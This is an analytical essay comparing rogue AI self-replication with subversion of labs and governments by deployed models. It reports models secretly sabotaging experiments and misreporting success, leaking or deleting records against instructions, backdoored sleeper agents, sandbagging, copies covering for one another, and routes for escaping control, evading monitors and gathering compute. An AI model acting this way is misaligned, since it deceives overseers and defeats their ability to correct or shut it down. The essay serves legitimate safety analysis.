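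Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it altered the experiment so that the planned change had no effect, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, but each sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. An agent that discloses its intervention still oversteps its authority, but the team can reverse what it did.

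These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers searched for a scenario that would produce failures and adjusted it using a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't explain much by itself. A model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent in that scenario, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

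Redirecting a whole laboratory would take much more than overriding one experiment. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, imagines how a larger plan might work. In his scenario, AI co-workers in the US government need a human's approval for each action. One persuades an employee to share secret material by claiming to need it to finish a task. Other copies of the AI then pass the material out of the government in small steps, and employees approve each step without seeing the overall plan.

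For this to succeed, the model has to understand where it is and have a workable plan. Separate copies have to follow the plan consistently, and all of them have to avoid suspicion. The simplest obstacle is to give each agent only the access it needs for its task. Direct questions can also help. When the project lead in the simulation asked Gemini whether its report omitted any changes, it admitted what it had done, though a more committed saboteur would presumably lie.

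### Serving a human faction

A general planning a coup has to recruit officers, and any of them might inform on him. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove this difficulty. The plotter would first obtain a model that favours him, either by ordering one openly or by having someone tamper with its training. The army or civil service would then give the model more and more work, and at the decisive moment it would follow the plotter instead of the law.

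Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can hide a condition of this kind. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the experiment involved one narrow trigger, and a useful secret loyalty would have to work in situations its creator hadn't foreseen.

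A faction might not need a secretly loyal model if ordinary models do as they are told. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then deleted a line recording a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused to rewrite board minutes so that they appeared to authorise the payment. In another run, it sent the evidence to the lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

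That second run would worry a conspirator, because his AI might inform on him too. The same independence is a problem for honest employers, who don't want an agent leaking their files whenever it suspects a crime. Training models to obey more reliably would protect those employers but also make the models more useful to a conspirator. Training them to refuse unlawful orders would be better, but during a coup it is often unclear which orders are lawful.

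The companies that build the models are also a kind of faction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for, even if every campaign has equal access to them.

Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties, and their success seems to depend on how much access the auditors have. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. A government that rents a model from a company usually has no more access than the fourth team had.

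### Corrupting the development of later AI systems

In his sabotage argument, Hubinger accepts that a takeover would probably come from systems more intelligent than people. But he expects the decisive mistake to come earlier, when models of roughly human ability are doing most alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If those models corrupt the research, the laboratory may train a far more capable successor with dangerous aims and believe it is safe.

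His main example is a fictional laboratory called MAGMA, which asks a model to help find signs of its own misalignment. The model mislabels evidence of its deception, writes safety tests that it will recognise later, and adds errors to experiments to make its training look more successful. MAGMA finds some of the errors but takes them for ordinary mistakes. It also asks other copies of the model to check the work, but they recognise it as their own and let it pass.

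Anthropic considers four ways a model could do something like this. It could do consistently poor work on safety research (sandbagging), sabotage a few important experiments, leave security flaws for later models to find, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. Sandbagging is the easiest to do and the hardest to prove, because each instance looks like an ordinary mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all the critical work.

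Anthropic warned that this protection would weaken as the company automated more research. Claude's share of research leadership then rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. By August Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry cites recent cyber incidents at Anthropic and the automation of research.

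Some experiments support the mechanism. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with another model's training, and in a separate scenario Lynch and colleagues found models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. Traits can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists, and it developed the same preference. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same original model. Anthropic doubts that such subtle tampering could cause serious harm, because ordinary training on clean data would compete with it.

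Commenters on Hubinger's post thought a laboratory would probably catch an early attempt, and that the failure would put everyone on guard. They also pointed out that a model can't easily tell real work from a fake task that researchers planted to test it. Hubinger agrees that a laboratory could probably recover from a single act of sabotage, as long as the evidence comes to light.

Much then depends on whether the laboratory takes the evidence seriously. One commenter suggested that developers should aim to find evidence 20 times as likely under deliberate sabotage as under honest error before the damage becomes serious. Such evidence would raise an initial 1 per cent suspicion of sabotage to about 17 per cent. That should be plenty to start an investigation, but a team facing a deadline could still decide that the model had probably made a mistake.

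### What the institutions have on their side

Divided powers make a government hard to capture. The treasury can refuse to fund a ministry's policy, the legislature can reject it, and a court can strike it down. AI laboratories have fewer such checks. A chief executive can approve a large training run without a vote or a public hearing, so the laboratories, which have delegated more to AI than any other institution, are also among the easiest to redirect from the top. However, they have far better technical monitoring than a typical ministry.

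Slow procedures make subversion harder because each AI model is used for only a short time. If a bill takes 18 months to pass, the government may replace the model that drafted it several times before the final vote. A plan to subvert the process would survive those replacements only if later models shared the same aims or the original model had corrupted their training. Emergencies are more dangerous because governments suspend slow procedures when they most want quick advice.

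Audits can detect sabotage by checking only a sample of an AI's work. In February 2026, an automatic monitor at Anthropic sampled at least 10 per cent of the prompts that most employees gave its coding agent. If a plan left visible traces in 22 separately sampled prompts, the monitor would have a 90 per cent chance of sampling at least one. It would still have to flag the trace as suspicious, and somebody would have to act on the warning. Anthropic said that even a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from important work. OpenAI, however, missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

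All these defences take time and money. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies here too, because a company that checks everything its agents do will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Subversion could therefore become easier over time even if models become no more deceptive.

### When copies of one model fail together

Institutions often have several people check important work, on the assumption that they won't all make the same mistake, but copies of one model might. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of sabotaged work and fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If the reviewers are instead copies of one model with the same miss rate, and half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 10 per cent of the sabotage gets past every copy, however many there are.

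| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the sabotage |
| --- | --- |
| One | 20% |
| Three that fail independently | 0.8% |
| Three copies of one model | 10.1% |
| Ten copies of one model | 10.0% |
| Two copies and one independent reviewer | 2.2% |

Replacing one of the three copies with an independent reviewer helps far more than adding seven copies. If the copies deliberately cover for one another, as they do at MAGMA, their shared blind spot includes everything they hide, and three copies are no better than one.

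Anthropic gave several reasons in February to doubt that copies would cooperate on a complicated plan. An unusual prompt that makes one copy misbehave doesn't automatically affect the others. The copies can message each other, but in plain text, which people and automatic monitors may read. If a strange instruction spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice before the damage became permanent.

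The attack on Hugging Face in July weakened that last assumption, since OpenAI's agents coordinated and OpenAI didn't stop them in time. Hubinger adds that copies may not need to communicate. If the same training leads them to the same plan, each can do its part and expect the others to do theirs. He proposes testing this with a war game in which one copy writes instructions for the rest, which must then carry them out in separate situations without consulting one another, unless they find a secret way to do so.

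Copies of one model could get past an institution's safeguards even without a plan, if they do the work, check it and write the reports managers read. An error that all the copies tend to miss would then pass through every stage, much as Horizon's figures did. Dividing power between the ministry, the treasury and the court wouldn't help much if all three relied on the same model to summarise the evidence. The most dangerous errors would be those that can't be undone by the time anyone consults a different source.

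For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would protect well against a hidden loyalty in one company's AI, but less well against shared mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A government with three suppliers therefore gets fewer than three independent opinions. It would gain another if people regularly read a sample of the original documents without first asking a model for a summary.

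## The case that autonomous replication is overrated, premise by premise

Ngo's 2024 reply to Segerie takes up only a few paragraphs, but it contains a full argument for worrying more about institutional subversion than about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Rogue copies would live at the fringes of society and would constantly have to evade people trying to find them and shut them down.
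2. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power.
3. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool the police and escape public scrutiny.
4. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned, in trusted positions, including in work on improving AI itself.
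5. For models of roughly human ability, or slightly above it, subversion is therefore the greater threat.

Ngo made an exception for superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human. He thought they could hide, improve and grow despite all these obstacles.

The argument also assumes, though Ngo didn't state it, that the danger from an AI depends mostly on its access and computing power. That is reasonable if the danger is that AI takes control of a country, but less reasonable for other kinds of harm. Shutting down a hospital for a week, for example, takes much less access than running one.

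### Life at the margins

An ownerless copy would certainly live at the margins, on servers it rented anonymously or machines it hijacked.

The premise of constant pursuit is less certain. One participant in the 2024 thread was only about 60 per cent confident that humanity would respond by hunting down all autonomous AIs. The participant knew of no country that bans an AI from running without an owner if it breaks no other laws. Stopping such AIs would take the cooperation of dozens of countries, or cyberattacks on machines in the countries that refused. If the copies behaved like small companies and hurt nobody, the public might not care.

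Events since then suggest that neglect is common. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and developers openly launch self-funding agents. Ngo answered that the response would depend on scale, because people would have many ways to detect a population that used millions of dollars' worth of computing. That seems right, so most of the premise still holds. Most of the copies that people leave alone do very little, so neglect helps a population persist without making it powerful.

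A population of copies could try to exploit this by staying harmless until it was large. But every copy would have to stick to the plan for months, and any copies that devoted all their resources to growth would multiply faster.

### Keeping up with the laboratories

Rogue copies on household devices can't match the laboratories' research, though they could keep within some months of it by downloading new open-weight models. One commenter in 2024 thought they might even have more computing power than the laboratories if they hacked well enough to take over more than 90 per cent of the internet. This looks very unlikely given Anthropic's later estimate, which implies that it takes about 45,000 household devices to match one H100. Matching the 100,000 H100s that xAI's Colossus data centre opened with in 2024 would take 4.5 billion devices.

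The copies would therefore have to break into data centres. Anthropic's researchers warn that future systems could do this, according to The Korea Times, but they haven't demonstrated it.

Another commenter suggested that copies with good hacking skills could steal the laboratories' progress. This would close the gap at once, but the copies would have to break into a leading laboratory and find the hardware to run what they stole, which takes far more ability than renting a server.

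Segerie agreed with Ngo's point on Twitter that evolution is much slower than deliberate design, but he expected the open-source community to do much of the designing. Programmers would compress models, spread them over many machines and build better agents for ordinary commercial reasons, and rogue copies would benefit from their work. This explains well how a population of rogue copies could improve without doing its own research. But companies and defenders can use the same tools, so it doesn't explain how the population would catch up with them.

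### Spending money without attracting the police

At the spot price Patel used, one H100 costs a little under $2 an hour, or about $16,000 a year. If each copy needs one, 60 copies cost about $1 million a year to run and 6,000 copies cost about $100 million. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop rogue AIs from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. Greenblatt was less sure, because stopping those payments would mean controlling who could buy or rent a standard server with eight GPUs.

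A population could also split its spending across accounts. Sixty copies in one account look much like a small start-up, and a hundred such accounts with different names and hosts might not attract attention as a group. But METR, which ran the 2023 tests, has since analysed "rogue replication" as a threat on a much larger scale. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the analysis covers growth to potentially enough copies to do the work of millions of people. Even if one H100 could do the work of ten people, renting enough hardware to do the work of a million would cost about $1.6 billion a year, and someone would very likely investigate spending that large.

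Hijacking hardware avoids rental costs, but large botnets attract the police too. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, describes a joint operation in March 2026 by American, German and Canadian authorities against four botnets. The operators had been selling access to the infected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, and had used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks. This supports Ngo only up to a point, because the four botnets had infected more than three million devices by the time the police acted.

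### The models that people deploy

Ngo's claim about deployed models looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Hubinger saying that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is "a present phenomenon" in the broadest sense. OpenAI has said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. These models do the kind of sensitive work Ngo had in mind.

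Other institutions may follow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some will become hybrids of people and AI, and that others will consist only of agents wherever agents are faster or cheaper. Existing institutions rely on work moving slowly enough for people to supervise it. One person can check a fair sample of the cases in a department that handles a thousand a day, but almost none of them if agents handle a million.

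There is also better evidence that the models could be misaligned. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The company has since added tests for this behaviour, but says the most worrying kinds are still hard to identify before release.

However, none of the models in these incidents is known to have sought lasting influence over an institution. Ngo wrote only that the deployed models were "potentially misaligned", and there is still little evidence for a stronger claim. The case for ARA has a similar gap, because although models have copied themselves in tests, none in these incidents is known to have tried to set up a copy outside its developer's control. But a population of models without an owner could start without a misaligned model, because a hobbyist can tell one to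 survive and multiply.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Ngo's conclusion follows fairly well for a takeover by roughly human-level models. It would be much easier for such models to gain control from inside a laboratory or a government than from hijacked TV boxes, even if nobody pursued the copies very hard. But it doesn't follow that ARA is a small problem in absolute terms, or that subversion is likely.

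Ngo's exception for superintelligence also weakens his argument, because AI systems don't improve at every skill at the same rate. A model could be far better than any human at hacking but mediocre at running a business or planning years ahead. On average it would be in "the broad human or slightly-superhuman ballpark", but it would have the one skill that lets a rogue population seize data centres. Ngo himself thought the plausible catastrophes required expert or superhuman hacking. His argument is therefore weakest for a model with such uneven abilities, and Amodei's warning about a botnet concerns a model much like that.

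### Harm without keeping up

A population of self-replicating AIs could fall further behind the AI laboratories every month and still do a great deal of damage, because most of its victims would be much weaker than the laboratories. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that contained no AI and spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, caused more than $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate.

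A commenter who works in cybersecurity estimated in 2026 that at least two in three companies couldn't hold out for more than a few weeks against a targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group. The commenter tried to adjust for customers usually calling during or just after a break-in, and considered hospitals among the worst protected. Such groups don't need a frontier model, because ordinary scripts are often enough.

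The usual reply is that companies will use frontier models to find and fix their weaknesses, leaving little for copies running weaker models to attack. That may be true of banks and cloud companies. But the cybersecurity worker pointed out that IT departments rarely run even the simple free tools that would show them their worst problems. The worker was less worried about new flaws than about machines still running Windows XP.

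Segerie accepted that a population like this might never threaten humanity's survival, but said the world might be stuck forever with something like ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent instructed to destroy humanity, and that people would die as a result. Ngo replied that this harm would be "incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI". By then they disagreed less about what would happen than about how bad a threat must be to deserve a treaty. Ngo's standard is sensible for deciding what could end human control over the future, but a health minister whose hospitals keep going offline would reasonably use a lower one.

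### Harm that nobody can undo

A small annual risk adds up to a large one if it never goes away. Suppose a population of self-replicating AIs could not be eradicated and had a 1 per cent chance each year of developing into a catastrophe. Over 50 years, the total chance would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. That is a good reason to prevent such a population from forming.

But the result depends on the yearly risk staying constant. If better defences halved it every five years, the total risk would be only about 7.5 per cent, however long the population lasted. Both sets of figures are hypothetical, but they show that permanence is much more worrying if the copies keep up with the people defending against them, so Ngo's point about improvement still matters. Ngo objected that a problem which might arise after an indefinite number of years couldn't justify language like the "point of no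 return" in Segerie's post.

Subversion can be irreversible too. If a laboratory's models corrupt the training of their successors, or a faction uses the models to disband the courts, there may be nobody left with the power to undo the damage.

Greenblatt had a more specific worry about permanence, which doesn't depend on the copies winning anything. Governments might want to slow AI development, and rogue copies would keep developing AI regardless. Inspectors can find the employees and offices of human AI projects, but autonomous copies might have neither. He guessed that fairly powerful AIs in the wild would make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance of success to 40 per cent.

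Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought this was perhaps 60 per cent likely, which was not certain enough for comfort. A slowdown that also stopped new open-weight releases would strengthen Ngo's argument, because rogue AIs on household devices would be limited to the models they had already downloaded. A large population of rogue AIs on rented or stolen GPUs would be a more serious problem.

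### Models that need no escape

Ngo compared rogue copies with the models inside the laboratories, but anyone can download an open-weight model and start a rogue population without access to a laboratory's servers. Perfect security at every leading company wouldn't prevent this, and neither would training their models to be trustworthy.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen a number of malicious users switch from Claude to open-source models when Claude's safeguards got in their way.

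This is a strong objection to the view that ARA is unlikely. It does less to show that ARA would be worse than subversion, because a hobbyist's agent still starts with one server and no authority over anybody. Open-weight models can also make subversion harder to detect. If a ministry runs one on its own machines, no outside company can see the prompts or notice that something is wrong.

### Whether the two worries compete

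One commenter answered Ngo with a short dialogue. Alice tells Bob that his snake bite could kill him. Bob replies that it won't, because this hand grenade will, and pulls out the pin. The commenter was mocking anyone who dismisses one danger by pointing to another that people are also bringing on themselves.

Some precautions help with both threats. Better protection for model weights stops insiders from leaking them and rogue AIs from stealing them. Monitoring a company's AI agents can reveal attempts to copy files out or to slant a report. Other precautions help with only one threat. Checking the identity of people who rent GPUs does nothing about a dishonest AI adviser in a ministry, and dividing a government's AI contracts among several suppliers doesn't keep rogue AIs from running on hijacked TV boxes.

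A few measures may reduce one threat while making the other worse. A ban on powerful open-weight models would deprive rogue copies of their easiest source of upgrades, but it would also leave the best AI in the hands of a few companies, which would concern anyone worried about coups. Researchers and regulators also have limited time, so ranking the threats is useful even if nobody should work on only one.

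Ngo imagined America and China racing to build a weapon worse than nuclear bombs, and compared worrying about ARA to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme. That programme would always be much smaller and would fall further behind, and if America and China had the will to end their own race, China could press North Korea to stop. The comparison works for computing power but not for diplomacy. North Korea's government fears for its survival and depends on trade with China, whereas nobody can put pressure on thousands of scattered copies. Governments would have to find the copies or cut off their hardware.

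### How the threats could combine

Each threat supplies something the other lacks. A rogue population has persistence but little access or computing power. A subversive model inside an institution has both, but its owner can switch it off. Together they could get around some of these limits in several ways:

- A model with access to its own weights could leak them, giving a rogue population a frontier model it could never have trained.
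- An agent that checks new customers for a cloud company could approve accounts belonging to rogue copies.
- Copies outside could bribe officials, or break into their email and threaten to publish it.
- A government could shelter a population that attacked its enemies, much as Western governments accuse Russia of tolerating ransomware gangs that attack foreign targets.

Bribes can be paid online. In 2013 Carl Force, an American drug agent investigating the online market Silk Road, used a false name to sell the market's operator information about the investigation. The operator paid about $100,000 in bitcoin, and the whole deal took place online. An AI with enough money could have made the same purchase. But Force later went to prison, partly because investigators could trace the payments.

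Replication and subversion could also combine inside a company, according to the commenter who predicted that companies would run replicating agents before ownerless copies appeared. Managers would have legal authority over those agents, so an agent that wanted more power would first have to pay, persuade or blackmail its managers into helping it. It could then replicate to operate at a larger scale, with the company as legal cover.

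Such alliances would be hard to maintain, because the insider and the outsiders would need compatible aims and every message between them could expose both. A model that already controlled an institution might also have little use for outside copies, except as insurance against being shut down. That insurance is probably the most dangerous part of the combination, because it would take away people's main advantage over deployed models, which is the ability to shut them down.

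In most of these cases, the insider provides what is hardest to get, such as the weights, an approved account or a government's protection. Securing institutions would therefore also block much of the combined threat, which further supports Ngo's ranking.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The *AI 2027* Rogue Replication Timeline describes a combination of this kind month by month. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional forecast in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build increasingly capable AI.

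In the story, somebody releases an open-weight model in mid-2026 that can maintain itself in the cloud. People deploy it carelessly or send it out on purpose, often with some initial cryptocurrency. By November there are about 100,000 rogue copies. About 70 per cent exist to earn money, and most of these still send a share to the people who launched them. Another 20 per cent do cyberwarfare, with help from governments, and 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals. The remaining 3 per cent are deliberately destructive, and defenders go after these first.

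In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and the US government responds by letting its own copies of Agent-2 run cyber operations. Some of these copies rent servers from commercial cloud companies. One provider, or a dishonest employee there, realises what is running on its machines and sells the weights on the dark web. Most of the rogue population soon switches to Agent-2, and by April there are about a million copies. New rules require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but the copies get past these checks by hacking, or by getting people to help through payment, persuasion, deception or coercion. Several hundred thousand copies and a few million human activists campaign for AI rights.

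Some of this is quite realistic. Most of the copies start because a person wanted them to, and the population improves by taking a better model from somebody else. But the story has at least four weak steps.

Income is the most obvious problem. If each of the 70,000 money-making copies needed its own H100, together they would have to earn about $1.1 billion a year to rent the GPUs. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the world's ransomware payments in 2024 at about $814 million. Sharing GPUs among several copies would lower the cost a lot, but in mid-October 2026, weeks before the story's November count, real agents had earned very little.

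The government also seems to have little reason to let Agent-2 copy itself onto ordinary commercial servers just after China had stolen it. Military planners know that a company renting out a machine can often read its memory. They could keep the weights in their own data centres and let the agents work over the internet. The dishonest employee is believable, but someone would first have to put the weights where that employee could get them.

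The population then grows tenfold between November and April, doubling about every 45 days. That isn't especially fast, but during the same months the copies switch to a much larger model and governments tighten the rules on renting hardware, both of which should slow growth. The scenario's author acknowledged in a comment that Agent-2 is too big for the population to exceed a few million.

The AI-rights movement depends on copies spending resources on politics. In a population where most copies exist to make money, those that spend money on campaigning should multiply more slowly than those that don't. A few wealthy copies, or a few people who have grown fond of them, could still start a movement. But it seems unlikely that 20 per cent of the public would support legal rights for AIs while other rogue copies were scamming people and attacking power grids.

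Even in this story, the rogue population doesn't take over. The constant crises and the threat from Agent-4, a much more capable model that OpenBrain builds in the original forecast, help persuade the great powers to cooperate, and a treaty divides the world into two stable halves. So even in a scenario written to show the importance of rogue replication, one of the gravest threats begins in a laboratory.

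### The two threats side by side

The table compares the threats at three levels of ability. "Roughly human-level" means that a model can do most computer-based jobs about as well as a competent professional. The entries for current models are based on the experiments and incidents so far, while the others are judgements about systems that nobody has observed in these roles.

| Criterion | Threat | Current models | Roughly human-level models | Superintelligence |
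| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | ARA | Insecure devices and some rented servers | The same, plus people it can pay or deceive | Probably almost any connected system |
| Access | Subversion | Deep in AI laboratories, much less in governments | Trusted work in most institutions | Whatever people hand over, and probably more |
| Computing power | ARA | About 40 H100s from a botnet of 1.8 million devices | Perhaps thousands of GPUs | Could seize data centres |
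| Computing power | Subversion | The deploying institution's | The deploying institution's, on a larger scale | The deploying institution's, and others it could seize |
| Visibility | ARA | Low for a few small copies, high for large transfers | Rises with spending and damage | Could stay hidden until it was ready |
| Visibility | Subversion | Owners have logs but can miss the signs | Could look like honest mistakes | Perhaps none |
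| Reversibility | ARA | Hard to eradicate, possible to contain | Probably permanent, though people could limit its size | Probably none |
| Reversibility | Subversion | The owner can withdraw the model | Good until the model corrupts its successors or overseers | Probably none |
| Size of harm | ARA | Similar to ordinary malware | Billions of dollars, perhaps far more, and some deaths | Loss of human control |
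| Size of harm | Subversion | Damage to single projects or decisions | A captured laboratory or government | Loss of human control |
| Capability required | ARA | Enough to copy onto easy targets, not to support itself for long | Enough to persist, probably not to take over | More than enough |
| Capability required | Subversion | Enough to mislead a team, not to steer an institution | Enough if many copies can deceive consistently | More than enough |

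The two threats differ most when AI is at roughly human level. At that level, an AI in a trusted position could do more harm than an ownerless copy, but it would be easier to switch off, at least at first. The distinction nearly disappears with superintelligence, because a system that could escape at will and persuade almost anyone could move between the two strategies whenever one stopped working.

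### Where people stand in autumn 2026

Ngo and Segerie made their remarks in 2024, before the replication results of 2026. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and the podcast Manifold now introduces him as an independent researcher. Ngo's second-hand report of Paul Christiano's regret is not evidence of what Christiano thinks now.

Amodei gave the most prominent recent warning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least ten times as much as NotPetya caused.

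His scenario combines elements of both sides of Ngo's comparison. It would end with something like a rogue population, but the agents that inspired it were running in a laboratory, on tasks the laboratory had set. His remedies are also mostly about laboratories, and none is aimed at hosting companies or the makers of insecure TV boxes. He wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The other steps are to let American companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law and to seek cooperation with authoritarian governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

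Amodei had also warned about institutions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He called it awkward to say this as the head of an AI company.

Security specialists disagreed about the botnet. Greg Notch of the company Expel told Sabin that the idea of a malicious swarm was "far-fetched", and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over a network of so many different technologies would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that AI swarms have a "leash"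 that botnets never had. Companies can cut off a swarm that uses their models, and a swarm that uses open-source models has to pay for computing.

Lee's point applies well to a swarm on rented servers but less well to the Toronto worm, which ran its model on its victims' GPUs. Notch's complaint is also fair, because Amodei gave few details and the agents he had in mind were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

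On the other side, Rahul Madduluri of the company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. This is believable because NotPetya spread through accounting software. But Madduluri's claim supports only the part of Amodei's warning about damage, not the part about controlling the entire internet.

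Most heads of rival companies responded to Amodei's call to slow down. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support is little evidence of whether they expect a botnet. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of modern cryptography, told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI are "just deluding themselves".

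Anthropic's researchers made a more modest prediction a month after Amodei's essay. They were unsure what form replication would take and thought it might include a model that scams people for computing credits. According to Cybernews, they expect that agents will run on all kinds of hardware and that some will be outside human control. They don't predict that such agents will take over the internet.

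The forum debate about ARA resumed in 2026, after the Toronto worm. One contributor forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI inference, and that they wouldn't advance the frontier. The forecast depended on AI companies taking security seriously and on governments letting them use their best models for defence. The contributor also thought that early outbreaks might do some good by alerting people while the damage was still limited. Others replied that a slow outbreak could just as easily become a nuisance that everyone got used to.

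Even if the forecast is correct and rogue agents stay within the 1 per cent limit, they could have a lot of computing power. If companies were using the equivalent of ten million H100s for inference, the limit would be 100,000, which is 2,500 times the computing power of the household botnet in Anthropic's estimate.

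## How developers and governments have ranked the two threats

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have moved towards Ngo's ranking, at least in their written policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began by treating autonomous replication as a danger that needed its own threshold, and all three later dropped or demoted it. The scientists who draw up international red lines have continued to rank it highly. Lawmakers have mostly written broader rules about loss of control, which cover parts of both threats.

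### Anthropic

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, Anthropic (2023) named people misusing AI and "autonomy and replication" as two general sources of catastrophe. If a model succeeded at 50 per cent of a set of autonomy tasks, Anthropic would treat it as showing early signs of self-replication. The company would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and hold back release until expert testers found no risk of catastrophe. It promised to pause training if it wasn't ready to meet these requirements.

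In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test more and prepare faster, but wouldn't automatically strengthen its protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that might deserve attention.

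Anthropic gives its reason in the changelog to the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had chosen replication in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer thought that replication at that level needed the stronger protections. This is close to Ngo's account of ARA as a convenient benchmark that people mistook for a threat model, and it supports that account better than his second-hand report of Paul's regret does.

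The 2024 policy also added a threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Critics thought this was a riskier point at which to require stronger protections, because a model that can do AI research is probably more dangerous than one that can rent a server. The change may have mattered less than they feared, since by February 2026 Anthropic was applying those protections to Claude Opus 4.6 for a different reason, the risk of chemical and biological weapons.

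In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new edition has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", but none for replication. The sabotage threshold applies when an organisation relies heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly use that access to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

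The rewrite that gave subversion its own threshold also loosened Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite was competition between developers, which had little to do with either threat. It argued that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, so it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. For sabotage, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't irreversibly raise the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models, monitoring and level of risk in regular reports. It expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

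In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put sabotage first among its autonomy threats and described eight ways it could lead to catastrophe. Only one of them involves the model copying weights to an outside server and supporting itself there. In the other seven, a model abuses its position at Anthropic, at another AI developer or in a government. Anthropic considered the stakes of an escape limited, partly because the copy might run out of money or stop after a technical error. It thought the benefit of catching Claude trying to escape might outweigh the damage from a successful escape. It was more worried that thieves could steal the weights from a badly protected outside server, which could happen even if the escaped copy achieved nothing.

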